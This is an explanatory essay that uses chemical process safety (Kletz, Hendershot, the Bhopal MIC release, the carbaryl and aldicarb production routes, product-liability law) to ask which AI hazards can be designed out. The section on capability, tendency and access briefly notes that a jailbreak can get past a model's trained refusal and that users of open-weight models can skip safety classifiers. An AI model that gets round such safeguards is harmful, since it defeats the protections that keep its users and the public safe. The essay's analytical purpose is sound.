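# Process hazards and product hazards: which AI risks can be designed out and which come with the capability

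## Hazards, safeguards and inherently safer design

Inherently safer design removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment or rules to control it. Chemical engineers developed the approach in the 1970s and have long known that it cannot remove every hazard. A refinery can hold smaller stocks of gasoline and run simpler equipment, but it cannot make gasoline that does not burn, because engines need it to burn. The process safety engineer Dennis Hendershot wrote in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, that the property that makes a material hazardous is sometimes the one that makes it useful.

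AI developers have met a version of the same problem. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them when a user told it to. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Some hazards of such a model may be avoidable through better design, like those of an oversized storage tank, while others may be inseparable from what makes the model useful, like the flammability of gasoline.

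### Hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary for answering that comes from chemical plants. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines a hazard as "an inherent physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential for causing harm", where harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives as examples the fast-spinning blade of a rotary lawn mower, a cylinder of air compressed to 500 pounds per square inch, the flammability of gasoline and the toxicity of chlorine gas. The hazard belongs either to the material or to the conditions in which people use it. Compressed air is hazardous because of its pressure, so releasing the pressure removes the hazard. Chlorine is itself toxic, so a plant can eliminate that hazard only by no longer using chlorine.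 The words "physical or chemical" don't fit software, so for AI we can define a hazard more loosely as a property of a thing, or of its conditions of use, that has the potential to cause harm.

Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* gives a simplified formula:

Risk = Frequency × Consequence

If a plant has one toxic release a year and each release kills one person, the risk is one death a year. If engineers build a barrier that stops nine in ten releases from reaching anyone, the risk falls to a tenth of a death a year, but the hazard is unchanged because the same poison is still in the tank. The weakness of multiplying frequency by deaths is that it gives the same risk for an accident that kills one person every year and one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years, though few people would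 treat those as equivalent.

Frequency is even harder to estimate when harm is deliberate. The glossary has a separate entry for security risk, where the likelihood depends on someone choosing an attractive target and exploiting a weakness in it. Much of the concern about AI models is about deliberate harm.

### Kletz's lecture

Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave the first full statement of the idea in 1977. The industry had recently had two disasters, an explosion at Flixborough in England that killed 28 people in 1974 and a chemical release at Seveso, near Milan, that sickened many more in 1976. The National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012) recounts how Kletz, in a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry at Widnes titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", questioned whether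 plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, or such high temperatures and pressures. Designers had seldom asked this. In Kletz's words, they had given "no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever amount the design called for. He expected that large inventories would often be unavoidable, and in those cases he relied on good design and operation to keep the material under control. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer", but this later became "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described a class of electrical equipment. Kletz and his later co-author Amyotte wrote of inherently safer plants, never inherently safe ones, because they reasoned that nobody can remove every hazard.

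### Four kinds of safeguard

Hendershot sorts safeguards into inherent, passive, active and procedural, and illustrates all four with a lawn mower. The inherent solution is to cut the grass without a blade, for example with a string trimmer. Hendershot adds that sheep or goats might be safer still, though keeping animals has its own safety problems. A passive safeguard works just by being there. The mower's deck keeps hands and feet away from the blade with no sensor or moving part, but it doesn't slow the blade. An active safeguard has to detect something and then act, like the "dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A procedural safeguard depends on people doing what they have learned to do, such as putting on steel-toed shoes and safety glasses before mowing.

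According to Hendershot, the order "usually (but not always)" runs from most to least reliable. A machine without a blade cannot cut off a toe, whereas a switch can jam and a hurried owner can leave the shoes indoors. The National Research Council adds that any safeguard can make a large release less likely, but keeping only a little of a poison at a plant also limits how much can escape if every other protection fails at once.

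The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Hendershot describes a reaction that could run out of control and reach 120 pounds per square inch, inside a vessel strong enough for 200. Some engineers would call that design inherently safer, while others would call it passive because the pressure still builds up and only the steel contains it. In CEP, he argued that the label does not matter if the design is good. That seems right for a chemical plant, but the label matters more for AI models, where people often disagree about whether a hazard has been removed or only contained.

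The Center for Chemical Process Safety groups the ways of making a design inherently safer under four verbs:

- Substitute: use a less hazardous material or method, as a town swimming pool does when it disinfects water with a solid chlorinating agent in place of cylinders of chlorine gas.
- Minimize: use less of the hazardous thing, as in home refrigerators that run on as little as 120 grams of flammable isobutane.
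- Moderate: use it in a milder form or under milder conditions, as Alfred Nobel did in 1867 when he absorbed nitroglycerine in an inert carrier and so invented dynamite.
- Simplify: take out needless complexity so that people make fewer mistakes, as a railway pioneer urged in 1828 for the controls of steam locomotives.

A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based latex paint is inherently safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire and solvent toxicity. But it is also mild enough for microorganisms to grow in, which can ruin the paint and endanger the user, so the manufacturer adds a biocide as a safeguard. Replacing refrigerants also created a new hazard, on a larger scale. Early refrigeration systems used ammonia, sulfur dioxide or flammable hydrocarbons. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither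 flammable nor poisonous, but scientists later found that they were damaging the environment.

Under the definition that the Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010, engineers can call a technology inherently safer only by comparison with another technology, and only if they state the hazard, the location and the affected population. An AI developer who calls a new model "safer" should likewise tell the public which model it is safer than, for which hazard, where, and for whom.

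### The parts of an AI system

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing, translating and coding, whereas older AI programs did one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. The model's core is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm, not a programmer, adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, and the same set of weights holds everything the model has learned, both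 helpful and harmful.

After pretraining, developers refine the base model through post-training. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples they have chosen. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training shapes the model's abilities as well as its behaviour, and recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage.

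People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combined the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a computer, and add software that lets it plan and act over many steps toward a goal. A model equipped this way is called an AI agent. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect certain kinds of requests or answers and block or redirect them. A classifier is an active safeguard in Hendershot's scheme because it has to detect something and then act. It does not change the model, and it protects only where somebody keeps it running. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, and the people who download them can run the model without a classifier.

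Writers on AI risk have begun to rank these safeguards as engineers do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) start from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards, which puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. They arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, from the training data outward to the model, the system around it and the wider world, though they doubt that anyone can yet predict which measures will work best. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, likewise recommends trying to eliminate the hazard before falling back on guardrails. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that current AI research and development pays too little attention to designs that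 avoid hazards altogether. They also hold that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines, so good scores for a model tested on its own do not establish safety.

### Capability, tendency and access

Suppose a model can write a convincing phishing email, which poses as a message from a trusted sender to trick the reader into giving up a password. Suppose it is also inclined to write such emails and has an email account. These are separate facts about its capability, its tendency and its access. Capability is what the model can do when it tries, given its tools. Tendency is what it is inclined to do. Access covers the tools, data, permissions and connections that people have given it, as well as who may use it.

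The model's capability, its tendency to write phishing emails and its access to an email account each affect the danger differently. Training the model to refuse removes the tendency but not the capability, so a user who finds wording that gets round the refusal (a "jailbreak") still obtains the email. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, makes the same point about GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model that usually declined politely to produce harmful content but produced it when jailbroken. Closing the email account stops the model from sending anything itself, although a criminal with access to the model can paste its text into their own message. If the model writes bad phishing emails, the tendency and the account do little damage until somebody connects a better model to the same account.

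Sharkey and colleagues call tendencies "propensities", and their term "available affordances" covers roughly what access does. They also distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any imaginable set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself. In their example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can browse the web to find a calculator. Similarly, if the phishing model loses its email account but keeps its web browser, it may be able to open a new account, in which case closing the old one removed less of the hazard than it appeared to.

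Capability and tendency are properties of the trained model, while access is a condition of use, like the pressure in an air cylinder. A company can cut off a tool or a group of users in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. To change what the model knows or how it tends to behave, the company has to change the weights or train a new model.

### Earlier uses in machine learning

Researchers first applied inherent safety to machine learning when most AI systems still did a single job. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, had sorted 24 principles from across engineering into four categories, one of which was inherently safe design. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied these categories to programs that predict outcomes such as medical diagnoses and loan repayments. For these programs, inherently safe design meant choosing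 models that people can interpret and leaving out any input that does not cause the outcome. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) followed Varshney's four categories but says the field was still "far from reaching" inherently safe AI. It concentrates on safe failure and safety margins, and briefly covers procedural safeguards.

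## Process hazards and product hazards in chemical manufacture

A process hazard comes from how people make or operate a product, and another method could avoid it while delivering the same product. A product hazard comes from the product itself and is present however the product was made. An engineer can tell which kind a plant has by asking whether the hazard would remain if a different method were used to make the same product.

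A factory that makes metal screws has both process hazards and product hazards. Ashford and Zwetsloot (1999) describe its stages of production in *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*. Casting the screws exposes workers to toxic fumes and molten metal. Electroplating involves toxic and corrosive chemicals, and the solvents used to remove grease can be toxic and flammable. These are process hazards, because the factory could change any of these methods and still sell the same screw. The screw may also have sharp edges, which are a product hazard because they could cut someone whichever solvent the factory used. Ashford and Zwetsloot expected a firm to change the cleaning fairly easily, the plating with some discomfort and the casting hardly ever, because casting is its core technology. A firm may therefore have little wish to remove a process hazard even when it could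 in principle.

### Carbaryl with and without MIC

Union Carbide made the insecticide carbaryl by two different methods at its site in Institute, West Virginia, so carbaryl is a good case for comparing methods. The company began shipping it from Institute in 1961, under the name Sevin. It made carbaryl without methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and highly toxic liquid, until 1977, and with MIC from 1978. In 1984 MIC escaped from a similar plant at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. In 2008 an explosion at Institute killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank. The US Chemical Safety Board then asked for an independent study of the site, which became the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

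Both ways of making carbaryl start with naphthol, methylamine and phosgene, a poisonous gas used as a weapon in the First World War. In the older route, naphthol reacts with phosgene, and the result reacts with methylamine. In the newer route, phosgene reacts with methylamine first to produce methyl isocyanate (MIC), which then reacts with naphthol. *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway*, a one-page summary of the Bhopal disaster from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, calls the older route inherently safer but more expensive to run.

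Union Carbide switched because the older route was highly corrosive, produced a good deal of waste and converted less of the naphthol into carbaryl. According to an internal company report, the share of naphthol converted rose from 86 to 92 percent after the switch. New environmental laws added to the pressure to change. In the 1970s the federal government had set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and was tightening the rules on air and water pollution, and the National Research Council concluded that concern about pollution was the main reason for the change.

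Both routes produced the same carbaryl. It is moderately toxic to mammals and toxic to aquatic life, and gardeners had to be as careful with it in 1979 as in 1977. The differences were all in manufacturing. The older route polluted a little every day. It also needed phosgene, though not at Institute, because the company brought in the intermediates (substances a manufacturer makes only to use up in a later step) from elsewhere. The newer route produced less waste but required a large supply of MIC. Carbaryl soon used more MIC than any other product at Institute. At its peak the site made over 40 million pounds of MIC a year and stored up to a million pounds at a time.

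The Bhopal disaster showed the danger of storing MIC in large quantities. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary kept it at the Bhopal plant as an intermediate for pesticides. The plant was not producing MIC on the night of December 2, 1984, when water got into a storage tank, reacted with the MIC and heated it. According to the National Research Council, the plant had moved the refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction to another area. The scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was not running, and the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. More than 40 tons escaped into the poor neighbourhoods around the plant. Reports put the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. IChemE gives an official toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

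A row of safeguards like this can look much stronger on paper than it is. If each of three safeguards has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, and each fails independently of the others, the chance that all three fail together is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a trillion.

The safeguards at Bhopal failed from a common cause, poor management, which had let one after another lapse. A plant making carbaryl by the older route would have had no methyl isocyanate to contain.

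The National Research Council says that the switch at Institute may well have lowered the overall risk of making carbaryl, even though it was a step in the "wrong" direction for anyone looking only at MIC. The answer depends on how harmful the old pollution was, and on how likely and how bad a release of MIC would have been. The committee did not have the data to work this out. Researchers can count illnesses from pollution that reaches many people every year, but large chemical accidents are so rare that engineers have to estimate their likelihood from models. Engineers can say more about how bad an accident would be. In the 1990s the French company Rhône-Poulenc, which had bought the plant, calculated that if its underground tank released all 253,600 pounds of MIC, the gas could threaten lives up to 9 miles away and do serious or irreversible harm up to 28 miles away.

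### Using MIC as it is made

A manufacturer can also use MIC without storing it. DuPont used to buy MIC from Institute to make another insecticide, methomyl, at La Porte, Texas. After Bhopal, restrictions on transporting MIC cut off that supply, and in June 1985 DuPont developed a process for making its own. The process produces MIC as a gas and feeds it almost immediately into the reaction that makes the insecticide. The National Research Council reports that La Porte stored no MIC and had only a few pounds of it in the equipment at any time. That was too little to cause a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, although the gas was just as toxic.

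The later owners of Institute considered similar schemes. In 1989 Rhône-Poulenc looked at giving each pesticide line its own MIC generator. According to a National Research Council timeline, the company expected to have between 50 and 300 pounds of MIC at each line, whereas the site still kept up to 200,000 pounds in 2008. But four generators would also have created four places for an accident to start. The company drew up a design in 1991 but never built it.

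Bayer, the last company to make MIC at Institute, told the committee that it knew of 29 ways to make the chemical and had studied four alternatives in detail, but it kept its existing process. DuPont's process made less pure MIC, especially at startup, and supplied it as a gas, while Bayer's pesticide lines used liquid. A change in the impurities would also have required Bayer to get EPA approval for its pesticides again, and farmers might have switched to other products during the wait. The National Research Council found that no method was best in every respect. Bayer's choice posed a higher risk to neighbours from stored MIC but produced much less wastewater.

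Some of Bayer's reasons concerned the quality of the product, but others would have favoured any process already running. The equipment was in place, the staff knew how to operate it and EPA had approved the product. A company's own calculations may also understate the danger. In the committee's example, an accident would cost a firm $50 million and has a 3 percent chance of happening each year. The firm's expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so halving the risk is worth up to $750,000 a year to it. Harm to the neighbours isn't part of this calculation unless a court or a regulator makes the firm pay for it.

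In 2009 Bayer decided to cut the maximum store of MIC from 200,000 pounds to 40,000. But a smaller store fills up and runs out more often, so operators have to stop and restart the equipment more often, and accidents are most likely at those times. The 2008 explosion happened during a startup. The committee found no sign that anyone had weighed the danger of storing more MIC against the danger of more frequent restarts when choosing the 40,000-pound limit.

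After Bhopal, DuPont applied inherently safer design to MIC at its La Porte plant, but according to CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*, it had not taken the same steps with methyl mercaptan or chlorine. In November 2014, nearly 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that the plant used along with MIC to make an insecticide, escaped inside the production building. CSB (2015) found that four employees died from asphyxia and exposure to toxic chemicals.

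### Aldicarb

The plant at Institute also made aldicarb, an insecticide that farmers used on crops such as cotton, beans and peanuts to kill sucking insects and nematodes, which are tiny worms. Aldicarb is highly toxic to people who swallow it, breathe it in or get it on their skin, and it is also toxic to fish. Another manufacturing route might have avoided MIC, but the aldicarb would have been just as poisonous.

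The company could, however, change the form in which it sold the poison. It shipped the aldicarb to Woodbine, Georgia, where workers bound it to particles of gypsum. The granules gave off less dust and were easier to handle, so farmers were exposed to less aldicarb while spreading them, but any that reached their skin or lungs was just as toxic.

The quality of the granules also depended on how the company made its MIC. The National Research Council explains that impurities could spoil the coating, making the granules clump in farmers' applicators and shed more dust. This was one of the main objections to other ways of making MIC. If the objection was right, a process safer for the people of Institute could have produced an insecticide more dangerous for farmers. The committee got most of its information on this from the plant's owners, who had other reasons to prefer their existing process.

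The hazard eventually ended because Bayer stopped making the product. In 2010 the company agreed with EPA to stop making aldicarb by the end of 2014 and to end sales in 2016. Production at Institute ended sooner than planned. Local residents won a court order in early 2011 that prevented Bayer from restarting MIC production, and in March the company announced that it would not restart it, according to the National Research Council.

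Aldicarb and carbaryl are carbamates, a family of pesticides. The committee pointed out that making no carbamates, or no pesticides at all, would also reduce the safety risks. But society might then face other risks, such as lost crops, higher food prices and possibly starvation in developing countries that could not afford those prices. The committee did not try to weigh these risks, because it would have needed to know how much these pesticides benefit farmers compared with other pesticides or with none.

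A manufacturer could make carbaryl without the hazard of MIC if it accepted a yield six percentage points lower, more corrosion and more waste. Aldicarb itself is toxic, so a manufacturer could remove that hazard only by not making aldicarb.

### Gasoline and control

Gasoline, like aldicarb, cannot lose its hazard and stay the same product. Hendershot argues in CEP that when the hazardous property is also the useful one, people can benefit from a technology only by controlling it. He thinks refinery designers should still look for inherently safer options. He distinguishes a plant's basic technology, which in a refinery has to produce something that burns, from its components, such as pipes, pumps, instruments and procedures. Designers can still choose components that hold less gasoline or are less likely to leak.

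Those choices affect only the refinery. The gasoline then goes by pipeline and truck to filling stations and into millions of cars, where it is just as flammable. It therefore needs safety measures along the way, in the form of sealed tanks, pumps that shut off automatically and signs against smoking. MIC could also kill people outside the plant, but the plant's owner could protect all of them by storing less of it. No single company can do the same for everyone exposed to gasoline, and many of the people who handle it know little about safety engineering.

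### Changing the product

The examples of carbaryl and gasoline suggest that inherently safer design changes how things are made and leaves the products alone. The National Research Council describes it as a philosophy for designing plants that process materials, and many of Hendershot's examples from the chemical industry fit that description. Manufacturers used to make acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, with acetylene, carbon monoxide and nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound that may cause cancer. Most now make the same esters from propylene, whose main hazard is flammability. A European company that had stored many tons of phosgene built a unit that makes the gas only when the next process needs it, without changing the final product.

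But Ashford and Zwetsloot list reformulating the final product as one way to achieve inherent safety, and several of Hendershot's other examples do this. The table compares those examples with aldicarb and gasoline.

| Product | What users want from it | Hazard | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent-based paint | A coloured, protective coat | The solvent is toxic and can catch fire | Water replaces the solvent | Microorganisms can grow in the paint, so it needs a biocide |
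| Early refrigerants | Cooling | Toxic, flammable or both | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replace them | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Chlorine gas for swimming pools | Disinfected water | A leaking cylinder can poison people | A solid chlorinating agent replaces the gas | A chemical strong enough to disinfect |
| Nitroglycerine | An explosion | A knock can set it off | An inert carrier absorbs it, which makes dynamite | An explosive |
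| Aldicarb | Dead pests | Highly toxic to people | Gypsum granules carry it | The same poison, with less dust |
| Gasoline | A fuel that burns in an engine | It burns | None that leaves it useful as gasoline | The whole hazard |

Manufacturers could replace hazardous paint solvents and refrigerants and still give customers what they wanted. People who paint a wall want colour that stays on it, and the solvent only keeps the paint liquid until it dries. People who buy a refrigerator want cold food, which does not require a flammable or toxic fluid.

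Dynamite and the aldicarb granules are different because they still contain the hazardous substance in another form. Users of nitroglycerine had been accepting two hazards together, its explosive power and its tendency to go off when dropped. Quarries needed the explosive power, so Nobel could not remove it, but the carrier made dynamite less likely to go off when dropped. The solid pool chemical is similar. It disinfects as the gas did, but it can't drift across a neighbourhood if its container breaks.

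Using the same chemical in a different form can greatly reduce the hazard. Hendershot describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution in water for neutralising another chemical. The switch cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel downwind after a leak by up to a factor of ten, depending on the weather and the details of the leak. The plant could make this change only because the job did not require pure ammonia.

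A hazard may be hard for manufacturers to remove even if users have no need for it. CFCs removed a danger to people near a refrigerator, but they also destroyed some of the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things everywhere from ultraviolet light. Some manufacturers have since gone back to a flammable refrigerant, isobutane. Accepting a small amount of flammable fluid was one way to get good cooling with little harm to the atmosphere.

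Inherently safer design can change a product as well as a process, as long as customers can still use the new version for the same purposes. Chemical manufacturers can often change the process because customers seldom care which intermediates were used. Before changing the product, the designer has to find out what customers use it for and whether the hazard contributes to that use.

### When one plant's product is another's raw material

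Whether a hazard is a process hazard or a product hazard also depends on whose product is in question. Chlorine's toxicity is a product hazard for a company that sells chlorine, because the company cannot make it harmless and still sell chlorine. The Institute plant used chlorine to make phosgene, phosgene to make MIC, and MIC to make carbaryl. For a buyer of carbaryl, chlorine, phosgene and MIC were all process hazards. In April 1985 a Union Carbide report on research alternatives listed a general method for making carbamates that would have used none of the three. According to the National Research Council, that method would have needed palladium, a costly metal, and the plant would have had to recover most of it for reuse. The method would also have used carbon monoxide, which is toxic.

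When Union Carbide began making MIC at Institute in the 1960s, it did so only to supply other plants and sell to other companies, according to the National Research Council. MIC was then the product, and its toxicity was a product hazard. In 1976 the site began turning some of it into aldicarb, and in 1978 it began using it to make carbaryl as well, while still shipping MIC to customers in France, India, Brazil and the United States. MIC was now both an intermediate and a product. The company could have returned to the older route for making carbaryl, but it had no substitute to offer customers who ordered MIC itself.

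The same reasoning applies outside the factory. A cotton farmer sells cotton, and aldicarb is only one way to protect the crop from pests. A driver buys gasoline to get somewhere, and an electric car can make the same trip without it. If the product is the cotton or the trip, the toxicity of aldicarb and the flammability of gasoline are process hazards, because a different method could avoid them. The committee was taking this wider view when it mentioned the option of making no pesticides at all. Pesticide manufacturers and oil refiners cannot take it as easily, because society would be replacing the product they sell.

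Anyone who calls a hazard avoidable should therefore say which product they mean to keep and for whom. This applies to general-purpose AI models too, because developers sell them both to the public and to companies that build them into other products. A hospital that only wants help writing discharge letters could choose a model that knows little about computer hacking and lose nothing. But the developer of a general-purpose model also has customers who test network security and who pay partly for that knowledge.

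## What it means for a hazard to be inseparable from usefulness

A hazard is inseparable from usefulness if people can remove it only by giving up much of what they want the thing for. Asking whether another method could make the same product settles many chemical cases, but the yes-or-no answer does not show how much of the hazard a designer could remove or what users would lose. That depends on how the hazard and the use are connected. One property may be responsible for both, a common cause may produce both, or the two may occur together only in current designs.

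### Shared property, common cause and coincidence

A hazard is inseparable from usefulness when both come from the same property. A kitchen knife sharp enough to slice a tomato can also slice a finger, and nobody can make an edge that cuts only tomatoes. Similarly, gasoline's flammability makes it both useful as a fuel and dangerous.

Even when the same property makes something both useful and hazardous, there may be more of it than anyone needs. Water has to be hot to wash greasy dishes, but hot water also scalds. Hendershot cites a figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that 300 young children went to hospital emergency rooms every day with burns from overly hot household water. The agency recommended a maximum of 125°F. Turning the heater down to that temperature reduces the hazard and keeps the water hot enough for washing, but a heater set too low to ever burn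 anyone would supply only warm water.

When a hazard and a use have a common cause, they are different properties that come from the same source. In *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008), the New York Court of Appeals recounts a New York lawsuit over a quick-drying lacquer sealer made with a highly flammable solvent. The plaintiff proposed a water-based sealer as a safer design, but the plaintiff's own expert admitted that water-based sealers take hours longer to dry. The solvent evaporates quickly, which dries the lacquer but also fills the room with flammable vapour. A liquid that evaporated as fast but did not burn would give the same finish without the fire hazard, if chemists could find one that was otherwise acceptable.

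A hazard is easiest to remove when its connection to usefulness is a coincidence. Hendershot borrows an example from a book by the design writer Donald Norman, a kitchen stove with controls so badly laid out that cooks are likely to turn the wrong one. Cooking doesn't require that layout. Hendershot once worked in a chemical plant whose control room had essentially the same fault.

Only a shared property makes complete separation impossible in principle. People can easily mistake the other two for it, since a manufacturer that has always seen a hazard and a use together may conclude that the use requires the hazard. One check is to imagine changing only the harmful property. A knife with a blunt edge cuts badly, but a lacquer whose vapour could not burn would dry just as fast as before. Chemists may not know how to make that lacquer, but the obstacle is the solvents they have to work with,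 since drying does not require a flammable vapour.

### The separable share

Knowing the relation still leaves open how much separation would cost. The separable share, a measure devised for this reference, is the fraction of a hazard that designers can remove while users lose no more than a stated amount of usefulness. If e is the largest loss people will tolerate, as a fraction of the original usefulness, then

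S(e) = 1 − (lowest hazard among designs that keep at least (1 − e) of the original usefulness) ÷ (original hazard)

To calculate S, an engineer picks one hazard and a way to measure it, chooses e, and rules out every design that loses more usefulness than e allows. The engineer then compares the least hazardous remaining design with the original. S is 1 if the whole hazard can be removed and 0 if none of it can. Raising e never lowers S, because it only adds designs to choose from.

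Carbaryl is a simple example, with yield as a rough proxy for usefulness. Going back to the route without MIC lowers the yield from 92 to 86 percent, a relative loss of about 6.5 percent. We treat the plant as it stood in 2008, with up to 200,000 pounds of MIC in store, as the original design, and measure the hazard of a release by the size of that store. Bayer's plan to keep only 40,000 pounds would have cut the hazard to a fifth, and we assume it would not have reduced the yield.

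Carbaryl is also toxic to insects, which is why people buy it and why it is a hazard to bees. Both routes make the same poison, so a manufacturer could reduce this hazard only by selling a weaker insecticide. Suppose usefulness falls in proportion to toxicity. Any design that keeps (1 − e) of the usefulness then keeps at least (1 − e) of the toxicity, so S(e) = 1 − (1 − e) = e.

| Largest tolerable loss (e) | Design with the least MIC | S for an MIC release | S for toxicity to insects |
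|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Existing route, 40,000 pounds in store | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 percent | Existing route, 40,000 pounds in store | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 7 percent | Older route, no MIC | 1 | 0.07 |

At a tolerable loss of 7 percent, a manufacturer can remove all of the hazard of an MIC release but hardly any of the toxicity to insects. S(e) = e is a useful baseline because it requires no redesign. A farmer who sprays 7 percent less carbaryl loses roughly 7 percent of the benefit and spares the bees roughly 7 percent of the poison. Redesign has achieved something only when S is well above e. This can happen even when the hazard and the usefulness come from the same property. When someone turns down a very hot water heater, the danger of burns falls much faster than the water's ability to clean.

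### What the number hides

S covers one hazard at a time, so it can reach 1 while a product becomes more dangerous in another way. A factory that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide has removed the fire hazard, but Hendershot points out that carbon dioxide works as a solvent only at high temperature and pressure, which are hazards too. The alternative ways of making MIC had similar drawbacks. According to the National Research Council, a process that manufacturers use in Asia leaves about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC. At Institute's scale, it would also have needed very many reactors, which would have raised the risk of leaks. A process that Bayer ran in Germany until 2002 avoided chlorine and phosgene but generated large amounts of phenol, which is toxic and corrosive. An engineer therefore has to calculate S for each known hazard and separately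 look for hazards that the original design did not have.

The choice of e can matter as much as the chemistry. The hazard of an MIC release would be 80 percent separable for a manufacturer willing to lose 6 percent of its carbaryl, and completely separable for one willing to lose 7 percent. When Bayer compared ways of making MIC in 2010, it came close to setting e at zero because it gave so much weight to the advantages of its existing process. The National Research Council notes that the comparison left out how much MIC each process would store and how likely a release was, which are needed to calculate S.

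S also depends on whose usefulness counts. Yield matters to the manufacturer, which pays for the wasted naphthol. A gardener cannot tell from a bottle of carbaryl which route produced it, so by the gardener's standard the older route loses nothing, and S is 1 even when e is zero. People living near the plant might not use carbaryl at all.

S also depends on which designs people know about. A new design can raise S but cannot lower it, so any calculated value is a minimum. The first automobile air bags sometimes seriously injured or killed people, usually women and children, in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Carmakers could let owners disarm the air bag, but then it protected nobody. An engineer calculating S at that time might have concluded that no air bag could protect people without causing some of these injuries. Later air bags inflated with less energy, and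 Hendershot reports that they still gave adequate protection in serious collisions without causing serious injury in milder ones.

Of the carbamates the Institute plant was making in 2008, only carbaryl had ever had a production process without MIC. The National Research Council decided not to search fully for other MIC-free processes after Bayer announced that it would stop making MIC. If an engineer had calculated a low S for aldicarb and MIC, it might have reflected how little anyone had looked for an alternative process.

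### A safer version or a different product

American courts face a similar problem when someone injured by a product claims its design was defective. The standard summary of the law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), published by the American Law Institute, whose members are mostly judges, academics and lawyers. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the section, explain in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that plaintiffs must show such an alternative in most design cases, though not all, and that most American courts already required this.

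The Restatement's official comments explain how to apply the section and cover several things that S doesn't show. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court goes through them in *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co* (2013). Under comment d, a plaintiff can rely on a design that no manufacturer has ever used or even considered, if expert testimony shows it was practical. Under comment f, a court may weigh factors including the likelihood and size of the harm, the cost of the alternative design, its effect on the product's lifespan and appearance, and the range of consumer choice. Under comment g, a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by showing that the danger was obvious. This was a change from the previous Restatement of 1965, which judged danger by what an ordinary consumer would expect and gave "good tobacco" as an example of a product that was not unreasonably dangerous.

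Courts also consider the new hazards that an alternative design would create. New Jersey's model jury instructions describe a reasonable alternative design as one that is "practical, feasible, and safer overall". A design that removed the hazard that injured the plaintiff but created a worse one would fail that test.

No comment sets a value for e. In Massachusetts the plaintiff has to show that the change would not cause "undue" interference with the product's cost or performance, and juries usually decide what is undue. A jury may find a safety shield reasonable even if it makes a machine tool slower and more expensive. But the court may itself rule out an alternative if no reasonable jury could accept the loss. The Massachusetts court's example, based on an illustration in the Restatement, is a motorcycle. A four-wheeled car may be safer, but adding two wheels to a motorcycle makes it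 a different product, which would not satisfy anyone who wanted a motorcycle.

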